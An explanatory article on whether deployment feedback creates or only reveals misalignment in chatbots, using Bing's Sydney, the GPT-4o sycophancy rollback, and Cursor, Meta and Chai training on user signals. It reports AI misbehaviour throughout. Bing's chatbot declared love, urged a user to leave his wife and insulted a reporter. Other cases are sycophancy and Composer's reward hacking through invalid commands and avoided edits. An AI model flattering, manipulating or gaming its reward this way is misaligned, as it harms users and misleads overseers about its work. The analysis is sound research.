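# AI misalignment created by training on deployment feedback, as distinct from flaws that deployment reveals

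## How chatbots are trained and what their use sends back

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting how a given text would continue. A company trains the model, releases it, watches how people use it, and often uses some of what it sees to train the next version. Sometimes a released chatbot turns out to be misaligned, which OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* defines as behaving in ways that are out of line with "relevant human values, instructions, goals, or intent". The model may have had the fault before release, which only brought it to light, or the company may have created the fault by training the model on users' reactions. The two cases are hard to tell apart because both usually come to notice through user complaints.

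### Two chatbots that went wrong

In February 2023 Microsoft let a limited group of testers try a new version of its search engine Bing, which included a chatbot that ran on technology from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Roose (2023) described two hours with it in *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*. He deliberately pushed it away from ordinary searches, asking among other things about its "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of the psyche that people repress. After about an hour the chatbot began telling him that it loved him, and then that he was unhappily married and should leave his wife. When he asked for help with buying a rake, it gave sensible advice and then told him again that it loved him. GBH's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some crazy and unhinged things* (2023) reports that the same chatbot insulted an Associated Press reporter at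 length and compared the reporter to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin.

Microsoft attributed the chatbot's behavior to the length of conversations. *The new Bing & Edge*, the company's review of the first week, said that in sessions of fifteen or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into a tone nobody had designed. The review suggested that a very long session can confuse the model about which question it is answering, and that the model tends to pick up the tone in which people address it. Neither reason involves training on what users liked, and the first remedy needed no new training. Microsoft capped conversations at five exchanges per session and fifty per day, then loosened the cap slightly when testers asked for longer chats, according to its follow-up post, *The new Bing and Edge*.

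Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". The company's follow-up post made a weaker claim, that internal testing would not typically turn up sessions so long and intricate. Thurrott's *Microsoft Fiddles with Bing AI Chat Limits Again* called even that disingenuous, given what it had reported about the company's internal testing. The weaker claim is still easier to believe than Scott's, since an employee can type for two hours as well as a columnist can. Microsoft seems not to have thought that anyone would. Yusuf Mehdi, a vice president, told NPR that the company had not expected hours-long conversations that veered into personal territory. He also put the bad cases at a handful among about a million tester previews. At that rate, testers trying conversations at random would almost never have found one, but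 they might have by deliberately trying long, personal ones.

ChatGPT has shown the same weakness as Bing. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. The chatbot may correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that its safety training should have prevented.

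The other case is ChatGPT in April 2025. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, within days of release because the update had made the chatbot flatter users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the changes included training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Determining how much of the flattery came from that change would take a separate investigation. The suspected mechanism is that people sometimes press thumbs-up because an answer pleased them, and training then makes pleasing answers more common.

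If a chatbot fails as Bing did, that is a reason to test more, or to release early to a small group who can find the faults while little is at stake. Microsoft drew the second conclusion. If a chatbot fails because it was trained on user ratings, adding users won't fix the problem by itself, and the failure is a reason to reconsider what the model is trained on. A company that mistakes this kind of fault for a gap in testing may gather more ratings and train on those too. A company can also make the opposite mistake, removing user feedback from training when the feedback didn't cause the fault, and then release a model with the same fault.

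### From predicting text to answering questions

Both diagnoses depend on what happens to a model before and after people use it. The first stage is pretraining, in which the developer has the model predict each next word in a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing* (Mollman, 2023) repeats an example from OpenAI, in which the model might learn to complete the sentence "instead of turning left, she turned ___". The model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next word slightly more probable. Over billions of sentences, the model learns grammar, facts about the world and some of the biases in the text.

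Pretraining does not reward helpfulness. A model that has only been pretrained may continue a question with more questions, because the internet contains lists of questions. It can also write in the style of a manual, a quarrel or a love letter, depending on what the text so far resembles. Roose wondered whether the declarations of love he received came from science fiction in which an AI seduces a human, and added that nobody may ever know.

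The next stage is supervised fine-tuning. The procedure is much the same, but the model now trains on a far smaller and more carefully chosen set of prompts, each with a good answer. OpenAI describes the answers as ideal responses written by humans or existing models. The model learns to imitate them and so begins to behave like an assistant. In early 2023 OpenAI also described human reviewers who worked from written guidelines, and Mollman notes that the company had revised those guidelines in December 2022 after hearing users' reactions to ChatGPT. Those reactions were therefore already influencing training through the guidelines, without any user's rating entering it as a score.

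### Scoring the answers

Imitation is limited because ideal answers take time to write, and for many questions people can recognise the better of two answers more easily than they can write a good one. Reinforcement learning makes use of this ability to judge answers. In OpenAI's description, the model writes responses to a prompt, the company rates them, and an update makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The score used for the updates is called the reward signal.

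When the score rests on people's judgements, the method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A training run generates far more responses than people could read, so developers usually train a second model to stand in for the raters. The raters see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. From a large number of such choices the second model, the reward model, learns to give each response a number r, in such a way that the difference between two numbers predicts which response a rater would pick. A common formula is:

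P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the scores are equal, the formula predicts that raters choose A half the time. If A's score is higher by 1, the prediction rises to about 73%, and if it is higher by 2, to about 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so a score of 7 means nothing by itself. Some developers use another AI model instead of people to make the comparisons, and the rest of the procedure stays the same.

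The reward model then scores responses that no person reads, by predicting which ones raters would choose. If raters lean towards long, confident or agreeable answers, its scores rise with length, confidence and agreement. Its predictions can also be badly wrong for kinds of response that the raters seldom saw.

Few commercial chatbots are trained on a single score. OpenAI says it considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its Model Spec (the company's published account of how its models ought to behave), and whether users like them. Each reward signal gets a weight, which can matter as much as the signal itself, and in the simplest arrangement the total reward is a weighted sum.

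In an invented example, a user shows the chatbot a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.4 for how well users like it, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. With 80% of the weight on quality and 20% on users' liking, the candid answer scores higher overall, by 0.72 to 0.58. With equal weights, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.60. Training switches from favouring candour to favouring flattery when the weight on users' liking passes 0.375, even though neither measure has changed or contains an error.

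A deployment signal is any data produced by real use of a released model, such as ratings, return visits, purchases or conversation logs. A conversation does not itself change the model's weights. They change only if the company collects the data, decides what to keep and trains on it. GBH gives the impression that a chatbot's answers become more refined simply because people use it, which is misleading for these chatbots. Companies can collect data long before they train on it. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) was surprised that the April 2025 update appeared to be the first to train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, since OpenAI had been gathering it for a couple of years.

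### Checks before release

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o during the model's first year in ChatGPT, all aimed at personality and helpfulness. For each one, staff tested many small changes separately, combined them into a single candidate model and evaluated it.

Some of that evaluation takes place without users. In an offline evaluation, the developer runs the candidate on prompts prepared in advance, covering for example mathematics, coding or chat, and scores the answers. This test is easy to repeat and gives the old and new versions the same questions, but it covers only what somebody thought to include. A set of single questions could not have shown what Bing's chatbot did after fifteen questions in one conversation. OpenAI's staff also talk to each candidate to see how it feels to use. Separate safety evaluations look for harmful answers, and for frontier models or risky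 new products, testers inside and outside the company deliberately try to make the model fail.

In an A/B test, the company gives the new version to a small share of users, normally chosen at random, and leaves the rest with the old one, so any difference between the groups comes from the version they used or from chance. OpenAI compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. These are averages, so they can look good even when something goes badly wrong for a few people. In the first week of the Bing preview, the same week as Roose's conversation, 71% of testers gave the AI-powered answers a thumbs-up, by Microsoft's count. An A/B test can also shape a model without any training on the results, because launching the version with the better ratings selects for whatever earned those ratings.

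### When a measure becomes a target

A proxy signal is a measurable quantity that training or selection optimises in place of what the developer wants. OpenAI treats its offline evaluations as a proxy for how useful the model is to its users. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and the reward model's score are also proxies. Developers need proxies because a computer cannot directly measure whether an answer is good.

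Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a proxy stops measuring well once it becomes a target. Suppose the manager of a telephone helpline notices that her best staff have the shortest calls because they solve problems quickly. Call length is then a fair measure of skill, so she starts paying bonuses for short calls. Within a month, some staff are passing difficult callers to other departments or cutting them off, and she can no longer tell from call length who is good at the job. Short calls were a sign of solved problems only while nobody was trying to shorten calls for the sake of it.

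User ratings have the same problem. Training searches for responses that raise the score, and some of those raise it without being any better. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and that is surely true in ordinary use, but training can still find these responses.

One result is sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear, for example by endorsing a false belief or praising poor work. OpenAI also uses the word for validating a user's doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Such a response can please the user when they rate it but cause harm later, which the rating doesn't record.

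Reward hacking is the broader term, for scoring well on a reward signal in a way its designers did not intend. It can happen without a human rater, as when a model that writes code passes an automatic test by producing the expected outputs without solving the problem. Sycophancy is reward hacking when a model learns it because flattery scores well, since developers do not intend it. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, explicitly discourages it. But a model might also flatter because its pretraining text contained a lot of flattery, in which case the behaviour is still sycophancy but reward hacking does not explain it.

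Developers disagree about how much they should rely on users. OpenAI holds that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one in real use, so that deployment "aids rather than opposes safety". Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, set out instead to build a single product, with its safety work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures".

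## What it means for a flaw to be revealed or created

Training on users' reactions creates a flaw to the extent that the same model, trained without those reactions, would not show it under the same use. Any part of the flaw that this comparison model would also show was only revealed by release. The comparison model usually does not exist, so calling a flaw created usually involves a claim about how a hypothetical model would behave.

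"The same model" here means one trained with the same pretraining text, example answers and remaining reward signals, but without the deployment signal in question. A developer can sometimes build it by repeating the training without that signal, which researchers call an ablation run. The developer must still decide what to do with the signal's share of the reward. If users' ratings carried 20% of the weight in the total reward, giving that 20% to a quality score may produce a slightly different model from dropping it. If a company used ratings only to choose between two versions, the right comparison is with the version it would have kept without the ratings.

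The way the model is used also has to stay the same, because a model's weights alone don't determine its behaviour. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write deployed behaviour as B = f(M, S, C). M is the model's weights, S is what the developer builds around the model (instructions, memory, search, tools), and C is the setting, including who the users are. The paper describes two medical assistants that run on identical weights. One passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns its first answer. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies before it recommends anything. Training can't explain the difference between these assistants, since it was identical for both. For the same reason, a company that changes its model and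 its hidden instructions in the same week can't tell from the complaints that follow what effect the training had.

### Four failure rates

Most flaws appear only some of the time, so they are measured as a rate, such as the share of conversations in which a chatbot endorses a user's false belief. The definition compares the rate in real use for a model with feedback training and for the same model without it. To find out why their own tests missed the flaw, developers also need the same two rates on laboratory prompts. The numbers below are invented.

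| Failure rate (invented) | Laboratory prompts | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Without feedback training | 2% | 5% |
| With feedback training | 4% | 14% |

The developer's original model failed 2% of the time in the laboratory, and the retrained model fails 14% of the time in use, a rise of 12 points. Both the prompts and the training changed in between, and each one's share of the rise depends on which the developer counts first. Switching to real-use prompts first raises the rate from 2% to 5%, so 3 points are revealed, and adding the training then raises it to 14%, so 9 are created. Adding the training first raises the rate from 2% to 4%, so 2 points are created, and switching the prompts then raises it to 14%, so 10 are revealed. Both calculations are correct, but the share of the rise created by training is three-quarters in the first and one-sixth in the second.

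The disagreement comes from an interaction, meaning that the effect of one change depends on the other. New prompts alone add 3 points and training alone adds 2, but together they add 12, so the remaining 7 appear only when both changes are present. Training therefore adds 9 points in real use but only 2 on laboratory prompts. This could happen if users talk about their novels and marriages while the laboratory's prompts are about capital cities. Users' ratings would then reward the model for praising a weak novel, but give it little reward for agreeing that Toronto is the capital of Canada.

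Part of the 7-point interaction comes from measuring in percentage points. If training had doubled the failure rate everywhere, the rate in real use would have risen from 5% to 10%, and there would still be an interaction of 3 points. In the example, the rate in real use nearly tripled, so training had a larger effect there whether we compare percentage points or ratios.

Vishwarupe and colleagues found that the effect of instructions depended on the model receiving them. Coders scored 180 transcripts from three leading models under four sets of instructions, without knowing which set was in use. One set told the model to help users check its answers. It raised one model's score for this to the top of the scale and had no measurable effect on another's. A developer who had tried those instructions on only one of these two models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

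The definition holds use fixed, so the count for the invented example comes from the right-hand column, where 5 of the 14 points would have been there anyway and training on feedback created the other 9. A developer who takes the feedback out of training gets a failure rate of 5% in use, and needs to know that number before deciding whether to do so. Splitting the interaction evenly, on the grounds that it needs both changes, would make the 12-point rise 6.5 points revealed and 5.5 created, but no decision open to the developer removes half an interaction. The 10-point gap along the bottom row instead measures how much the laboratory's tests understate the failures of the released model.

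These are averages, so they rarely show what caused a particular bad conversation. At least 9 of every 14 failures would not have happened without the training. The true number may be higher, because the training may also have prevented some failures that the model without it would have had.

Companies usually have only the bottom row, because they test the model they're about to release and then watch it in use. In this example most of the flaw came from training, but a company that sees only the 4% and 14% could easily conclude that its tests missed something and write more tests. The left-hand column would not have been much of a warning either. On 500 laboratory prompts, 2% and 4% are 10 failures and 20, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in fifteen. To correct the mistake, the company needs the 5%, which it can get only by letting real users talk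 to a model without the feedback training or by running such a model on prompts it has recorded from real use.

### Models that change their users

In the example so far, real use has stayed fixed, but a popular chatbot changes who uses it and what they ask. People who enjoy talking to it may come back with more personal questions, while those it annoys leave.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this kind of problem a mathematical form. A prediction is performative when it influences the outcome it is supposed to predict. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ, so that each model has its own data. A model's performative risk is its expected error on the data it brings about:

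PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Here ℓ is the error on a single data point Z. Standard supervised learning assumes one fixed D, whichever model the developer deploys.

Their opening example is a bank that predicts whether borrowers will default. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of a group of borrowers would default at the ordinary interest rate, and that for each percentage point of risk it predicts, the bank raises the rate enough to cause another 0.2 points of defaults. The bank's first model predicts 10%. The bank raises the rate, some borrowers can't afford the higher payments, and 12% default. After retraining on the new data, the model predicts 12%, the bank raises the rate again, and 12.4% default. The next round gives 12.48%, and the default rate eventually settles at 12.5%.

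At that point the model is what Perdomo and colleagues call performatively stable, because retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. Its predictions are also exactly right. The bank sees that the group defaults 12.5% of the time, as the model predicted, but nothing in the data shows that the bank itself caused a fifth of those defaults. To find that out, it would have to lend to some of these people at the ordinary rate.

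Retraining doesn't always stabilize this way. The proof that it does requires an error function shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, and data that shift only mildly when the model changes. Large neural networks do not generally meet the first condition. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) derives stability from a different assumption, that the learner's average error over time comes to match that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. Stability in this sense concerns only the model's error, not the borrowers' losses.

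A model can even lower its error by making an inaccurate forecast, if the forecast influences the outcome. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, the bias of a coin depends on the forecast. The forecast with the lowest expected error overstates the bias, because overstating it increases the bias, and a more biased coin is easier to predict.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied when learning systems exploit changes that they cause in their own inputs, which the paper calls auto-induced distributional shift. Such changes can be welcome, as when a collision alarm makes collisions rarer. The paper's worrying example is a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks, because its score can improve through either better predictions or more predictable readers. Inflammatory articles may change who the readers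 are by attracting people with extreme views and driving moderates away. Exposure to a false story may also make it seem more accurate to existing readers, which changes what they click on next.

In one experiment, a program had to predict two random numbers, and the best guess for each was zero. Guessing above 0.5 for one of them immediately reduced accuracy but made the other number less variable at the next step. Under ordinary training, the program learned to guess zero. The researchers then trained many copies side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. When the population was large, the programs often learned to guess above 0.5, which reduced later error, although the researchers had not changed how they measured error. On a simulated news site, the same procedure made both the mix of readers and their interests change faster.

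The simulation had these shifts built in, so it doesn't show how much real readers change. It does show that selecting among versions can find an advantage that the training of each version missed. A company that keeps whichever chatbot brings more people back is selecting in the same way, but slowly and from far fewer versions.

The developer therefore has to decide whose use to count in the invented failure rates. Suppose the 5% came from running the model without feedback training on prompts from the other model's users, who had got used to bringing it their grand theories. Perdomo and colleagues define the error of one model on data produced by deploying another as the decoupled performative risk. With its own users, the model without feedback training might fail only 3% of the time. On the same prompts, training still raised the failure rate by 9 points, from 5% to 14%. Its full effect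 would be 11 points, because it also drew users into conversations where either model is more likely to fail.

An A/B test measures something close to the 11 points if it runs long enough for the two groups to develop different habits. Replaying recorded prompts measures the 9 points, but it works well only for single questions. In a long conversation, each user message responds to what the original chatbot just wrote, so the replay makes the other model continue a conversation shaped by the original's answers.

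Users also change for reasons unrelated to the model. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of this literature, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) separate the shifts a model causes from outside ones, such as the ageing of a hospital's patients. A chatbot gets different questions in exam season, and a developer who compares this month's failures with last month's will confuse that change with the effect of an update. The review also describes loops that make a prediction look wrong. For example, a hospital's model flags a patient as likely to return, staff follow up, and the patient stays well. Similarly, chatbot users may stop asking about subjects the chatbot handles badly, which lowers the failure rate without improving the model.

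### Bing, long conversations and user ratings

Microsoft attributed the trouble with Bing's chatbot in early 2023 to long sessions and the user's tone. The trouble looks like behaviour in conditions nobody had tested. Long sessions were rare, and Microsoft found that only about 1% of conversations had fifty or more messages. Microsoft also wrote after the first week that it had not fully foreseen people using the chat for social entertainment.

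The behaviour seems to be older than the February preview. Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, describes a complaint that Deepa Gupta, a user in India, posted on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022. Gupta wrote that a Microsoft chatbot named Sydney became rude after being compared with a robot and, when warned that it would be reported, insisted that nobody would listen. *Fortune*, which published Mollman's article, could not confirm that the replies were genuine, but Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was an old codename for a chat feature it began testing in India in late 2020. Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, recognised the same arguing and gaslighting in the thread that testers met in February. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* cites a *New Yorker* investigation from April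 2026, which found that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without telling them. If Gupta's report is genuine, ratings from the February preview cannot have created the behaviour.

Earlier feedback is harder to rule out as a cause. Microsoft said that the Indian tests had helped inform its work on the new Bing, which could mean anything from better menus to training on users' conversations. In a comment on *Bing chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the writer Gwern Branwen guessed that the chatbot was a GPT-4 model hurriedly fine-tuned on sample dialogues, without RLHF. He later added that he had been right. If so, no reward signal built from users' ratings shaped the chatbot, although some of the sample dialogues might still have come from users. Microsoft has not published a training record that would settle the matter. Its cap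 on conversation length doesn't help identify the cause either, because a cap suppresses any flaw that appears only in long conversations, whether or not feedback created it.

ChatGPT's weaker safeguards in long conversations are harder to classify. OpenAI wrote that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. That describes the failure but not its cause, and it is consistent with two possibilities. If the safety examples in training were mostly short, the weakness would have existed with or without user feedback. If users had rewarded the chatbot for staying warm and agreeable in long conversations, feedback could have made the weakness worse.

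The weakness has also been slow to go away. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports OpenAI's claim that its updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations. Nina Vasan, whose Stanford lab tested GPT-5 in October 2025, found the model good at recognising mental health problems, but told Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that it could not pick up harmful patterns over a longer conversation. OpenAI was still working on risks that emerge over time when it published *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026).

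The flattery in the April 2025 GPT-4o update is a better candidate for behaviour that training on ratings created. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's teams concluded that they had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked. This implies that the same model, trained with less weight on those exchanges, would have flattered people less in the same conversations.

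Even that case is mixed, because the late March version that OpenAI went back to was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. April's change therefore did not create all of the flattery that users saw that month. How much of the rest came from users' reactions depends on what had gone into the March version. The same flaw can count as revealed when the model is compared with last month's version, and as created when it is compared with a model that never learned from users. Feedback can also make a rare tendency common, which is called an amplified disposition, and the definition counts the increase as created.

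### Mistakes about timing and testing

A flaw first seen after release may have existed before it, though people easily assume that release caused it. Suppose a model fails badly once in 100,000 conversations. A thousand laboratory conversations have about a 1% chance of including a failure, while a million conversations with users will include about ten. The flaw then appears soon after release, even though training on user feedback did not cause it.

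The date of discovery also depends on what a company is looking for. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in early 2025 OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and that the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. If a company starts counting cases only when it begins to search for them, the count will rise from zero even if the model behaved the same way before.

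People can just as easily call a flaw created because an older model passed their tests, when those tests may have missed it. A model that passes 300 prompts without a failure could still, at the usual 95% level of confidence, be failing 1% of the time. General tests can also miss a model that misbehaves only towards the few users who reward it for doing so. For some properties, there may be no test. Vishwarupe and colleagues reviewed eleven benchmarks, most of them widely used, and found none that scored whether an answer helps the user to check it.

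OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced two new tests, one for answers that feed an unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT and one for answers to people who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. OpenAI ran both on the 15 August version of its default model, GPT-5, which it had launched before the tests existed. That version followed OpenAI's rules 50.7% of the time on emotional dependence and 27.3% of the time on mental health. The 3 October version scored 97.6% and 92.6%. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its models were getting wrong, so the scores don't reflect ordinary use, but they show that the August model already had these weaknesses when it passed the tests OpenAI had at the time. To learn whether training on users' reactions caused them, OpenAI would have to run the same two tests on an otherwise identical model that had never been trained on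 those reactions.

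## The routes by which use changes a model

To build a comparison model that users never influenced, a developer first has to find every way that users can influence a model. There are seven main routes. A company can use ratings directly as reward, train a reward model on users' choices, reward engagement, or choose among candidate models by A/B test. It can also train a new model on text that an older one produced in use. A chatbot's memory can change its answers without any training, and usage figures can influence staff decisions about the model.

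### Ratings as reward

Cursor, which makes an editor for programmers, trains a model called Tab on whether users accept its suggestions. Tab guesses what the programmer will do next and displays the guess, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the programmer would accept with probability p, the average score for showing the suggestion is:

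0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing it therefore pays only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

Cursor updates the weights by a method called policy gradient. The direction that raises the average reward J fastest is:

∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a)]

Here θ stands for the weights, s for the state of the user's code, a for what the model shows, π for the probability that the model shows it, and R for the reward. The term ∇ log π is the change in the weights that would make the same suggestion more likely. An accepted suggestion pushes the weights that way with a strength of 0.75, and a rejected one pushes them the opposite way with a strength of 0.25. The formula holds only for suggestions that come from the current weights, so after each update Cursor needs users' reactions to the updated model. In September 2025, releasing a version and collecting the data for the next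 step took 1.5 to 2 hours, and Tab was handling over 400 million requests a day.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted a 28% larger share of them. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Nearly all the gain came from leaving out suggestions that users would have rejected.

Cursor later applied the same approach to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reported that the company could release a retrained version as often as every five hours, after testing it. In A/B testing, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

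The team also found two cases of reward hacking. Composer issues commands to do things such as read a file, and the team at first discarded examples that contained an invalid command. Because Composer lost reward for failed tasks but not for invalid commands, it learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. The team fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it lost no reward for code it hadn't written. The team noticed in its monitoring that Composer was editing less, and changed the reward. Tab's reward of zero for showing nothing teaches it to withhold suggestions that would probably fail, but a similar zero in Composer's reward encouraged it to avoid difficult work.

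Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking a bigger risk but also harder to get away with, since a hack that passes a benchmark is less likely to satisfy people trying to get something done. The second claim is plausible for broken commands, which annoy programmers, but less so for flattery, because a user who enjoys it has little reason to complain.

Frequent retraining can leave an excellent record of how a model changed, if the company keeps every version and the user reactions used to train it. An investigator can then plot how often a behavior appears in successive versions. But the last version trained without user feedback may be hundreds of versions back.

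### Reward models trained on users' choices

Most chatbot users never rate an answer. Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can react to a message with a heart, but do so for only about 0.1% of messages. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a reward model on these hearts. The team took a million examples, raised the share with hearts to 10%, and trained the model to predict from the conversation whether a response would get one.

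The team trained three versions of a Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight on the heart score, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. All three used a weight of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions, with at least a million prompts for each. Compared with the version that ignored hearts, the version with a weight of 0.1 received 9.7% more hearts and scored 4% lower on helpfulness. The version with a weight of 0.3 received 28% more hearts and scored 16% lower. Hearts are rare, so a 28% increase means about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages.

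The third version also began saying goodbye too often. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have received one. The share of responses containing the word rose from 0.72% in the version without the heart score to 2.0% and then 2.8% in the two versions that learned from hearts. In one conversation the third version repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions that learned from hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the one that didn't.

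Meta's version with no weight on hearts is close to the comparison model that the definition of a created flaw requires. Its responses contained "bye" 0.72% of the time, compared with 2.8% for the version trained on hearts, so training on hearts created the additional 2.1 percentage points, though not every goodbye is a fault. The loss of helpfulness is harder to interpret. Han and colleagues suggest that pursuing hearts left less of a fixed training budget for the other two goals, so adding a different third goal might also have lowered helpfulness.

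The reward model also gave lower scores to some appropriate refusals, because users rarely send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. The team tried to filter out such examples, with little success, and relied on the safety score to compensate.

People's preference for agreeable answers varies with who is choosing and what the conversation is about. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared preferred and rejected responses in three datasets. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two models' answers, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 28.4% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 points. The gap grew to 23.4 points when the user had made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter. In Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by annotators in five countries, the overall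 gap was 1.5 points, and annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable answer when the user had made the same kind of invalid claim. The study did not train models on these choices, but a reward model would have much more flattery to learn from in the Arena votes than in Community Alignment.

### Engagement as reward

A company can also learn from users' behaviour without asking for their opinion. Chai Research runs an app in which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes training reward models on millions of the chatbot's replies, labelled by what the user did next. One set of labels marked a reply as good if the user kept talking, and another marked it as bad if the user asked for a replacement. The chatbot then wrote four replies to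 each new message, and the app showed the one that the reward model scored highest.

In A/B tests, conversations became up to 70% longer, and over 30% more users were still active after thirty days. Rewarding replies that kept the conversation going made conversations 23.6% longer and raised thirty-day retention by 12.1%. Rewarding replies that users did not replace made conversations only 3.6% longer but raised retention by 24.7%. Rewarding both kinds of reply raised retention the most, by 30.3%.

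Irvine and colleagues set out to make the chatbots engaging, and they succeeded as measured by conversation length, replacements, star ratings and retention. None of these shows whether people were better off, so a reply that kept a lonely person typing by making them anxious would have counted as a success.

Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, gives a more general reason to be wary of engagement. Lerman argues that people's quick, emotional reactions are more frequent and easier to predict than their considered judgements, so a system that learns from behaviour learns mostly about the quick reactions. It then shows people more of what provokes those reactions, and their responses become its next training data. Lerman offers a framework for social media feeds, not an experiment, but Chai's reward model also learned from whatever made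 people send the next message.

Retention can influence training even when it isn't the reward. Han and colleagues trained only on hearts, and they warn that retention is much harder to model because it depends on so much besides any one response. But they chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using Meta AI in the second week.

### Choosing among candidates

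When a company picks among candidate models by A/B test, users influence the result only through that choice. Picking one of k candidates supplies at most log₂(k) bits of information, which is 1 bit for two candidates and about 2.3 for five. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

The effect of those bits depends on how common the trait already is. In a hypothetical example, users always prefer a flattering chatbot, and each candidate has a probability p of being one. If the users' favorite of k candidates is released, the probability that it flatters is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is never more than k times p. With five candidates, that probability is about five in a million if one candidate in a million flatters, 67% if one in five does, and 97% if half do.

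*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) cites a tighter limit on how far such a choice shifts the distribution of outcomes. The limit is ln(n) − (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of candidates and ln is the natural logarithm, which comes to about 1.2 bits for five candidates. This is lower than 2.3 bits because only the best possible candidates become five times as likely, while good ones gain less.

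Reinforcement learning involves far more choices than picking among candidate models at launch. Meta's training on heart reactions ran for about 10,000 steps of 128 prompts, and for each prompt it selected the best of four responses. Those 1.28 million selections could carry up to 2 bits each, or 2.6 million bits in total. The useful information must be much smaller, since many selections teach the same lesson, some concerned helpfulness or safety, and the training penalised drift from the base policy. Still, a company picking the best of five candidates at each launch would need over a million launches to reach the same maximum. Small changes in the weights can also add up to behaviour that was very rare in every candidate at the start.

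A few bits of feedback are enough to shift a trait when the candidate models already differ in it. Suppose candidates flatter in 10% of their answers on average, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If the rates follow a bell curve, the highest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. If users rated candidates purely by how much they flattered, and the company released the top-rated of five, that model would flatter in 12.3% of its answers on average. If the company built each new set of five around the previous release, with the same spread, flattery would reach about 33% after ten launches. With a correlation of only 0.5 between ratings and flattery, it would still reach about 22%.

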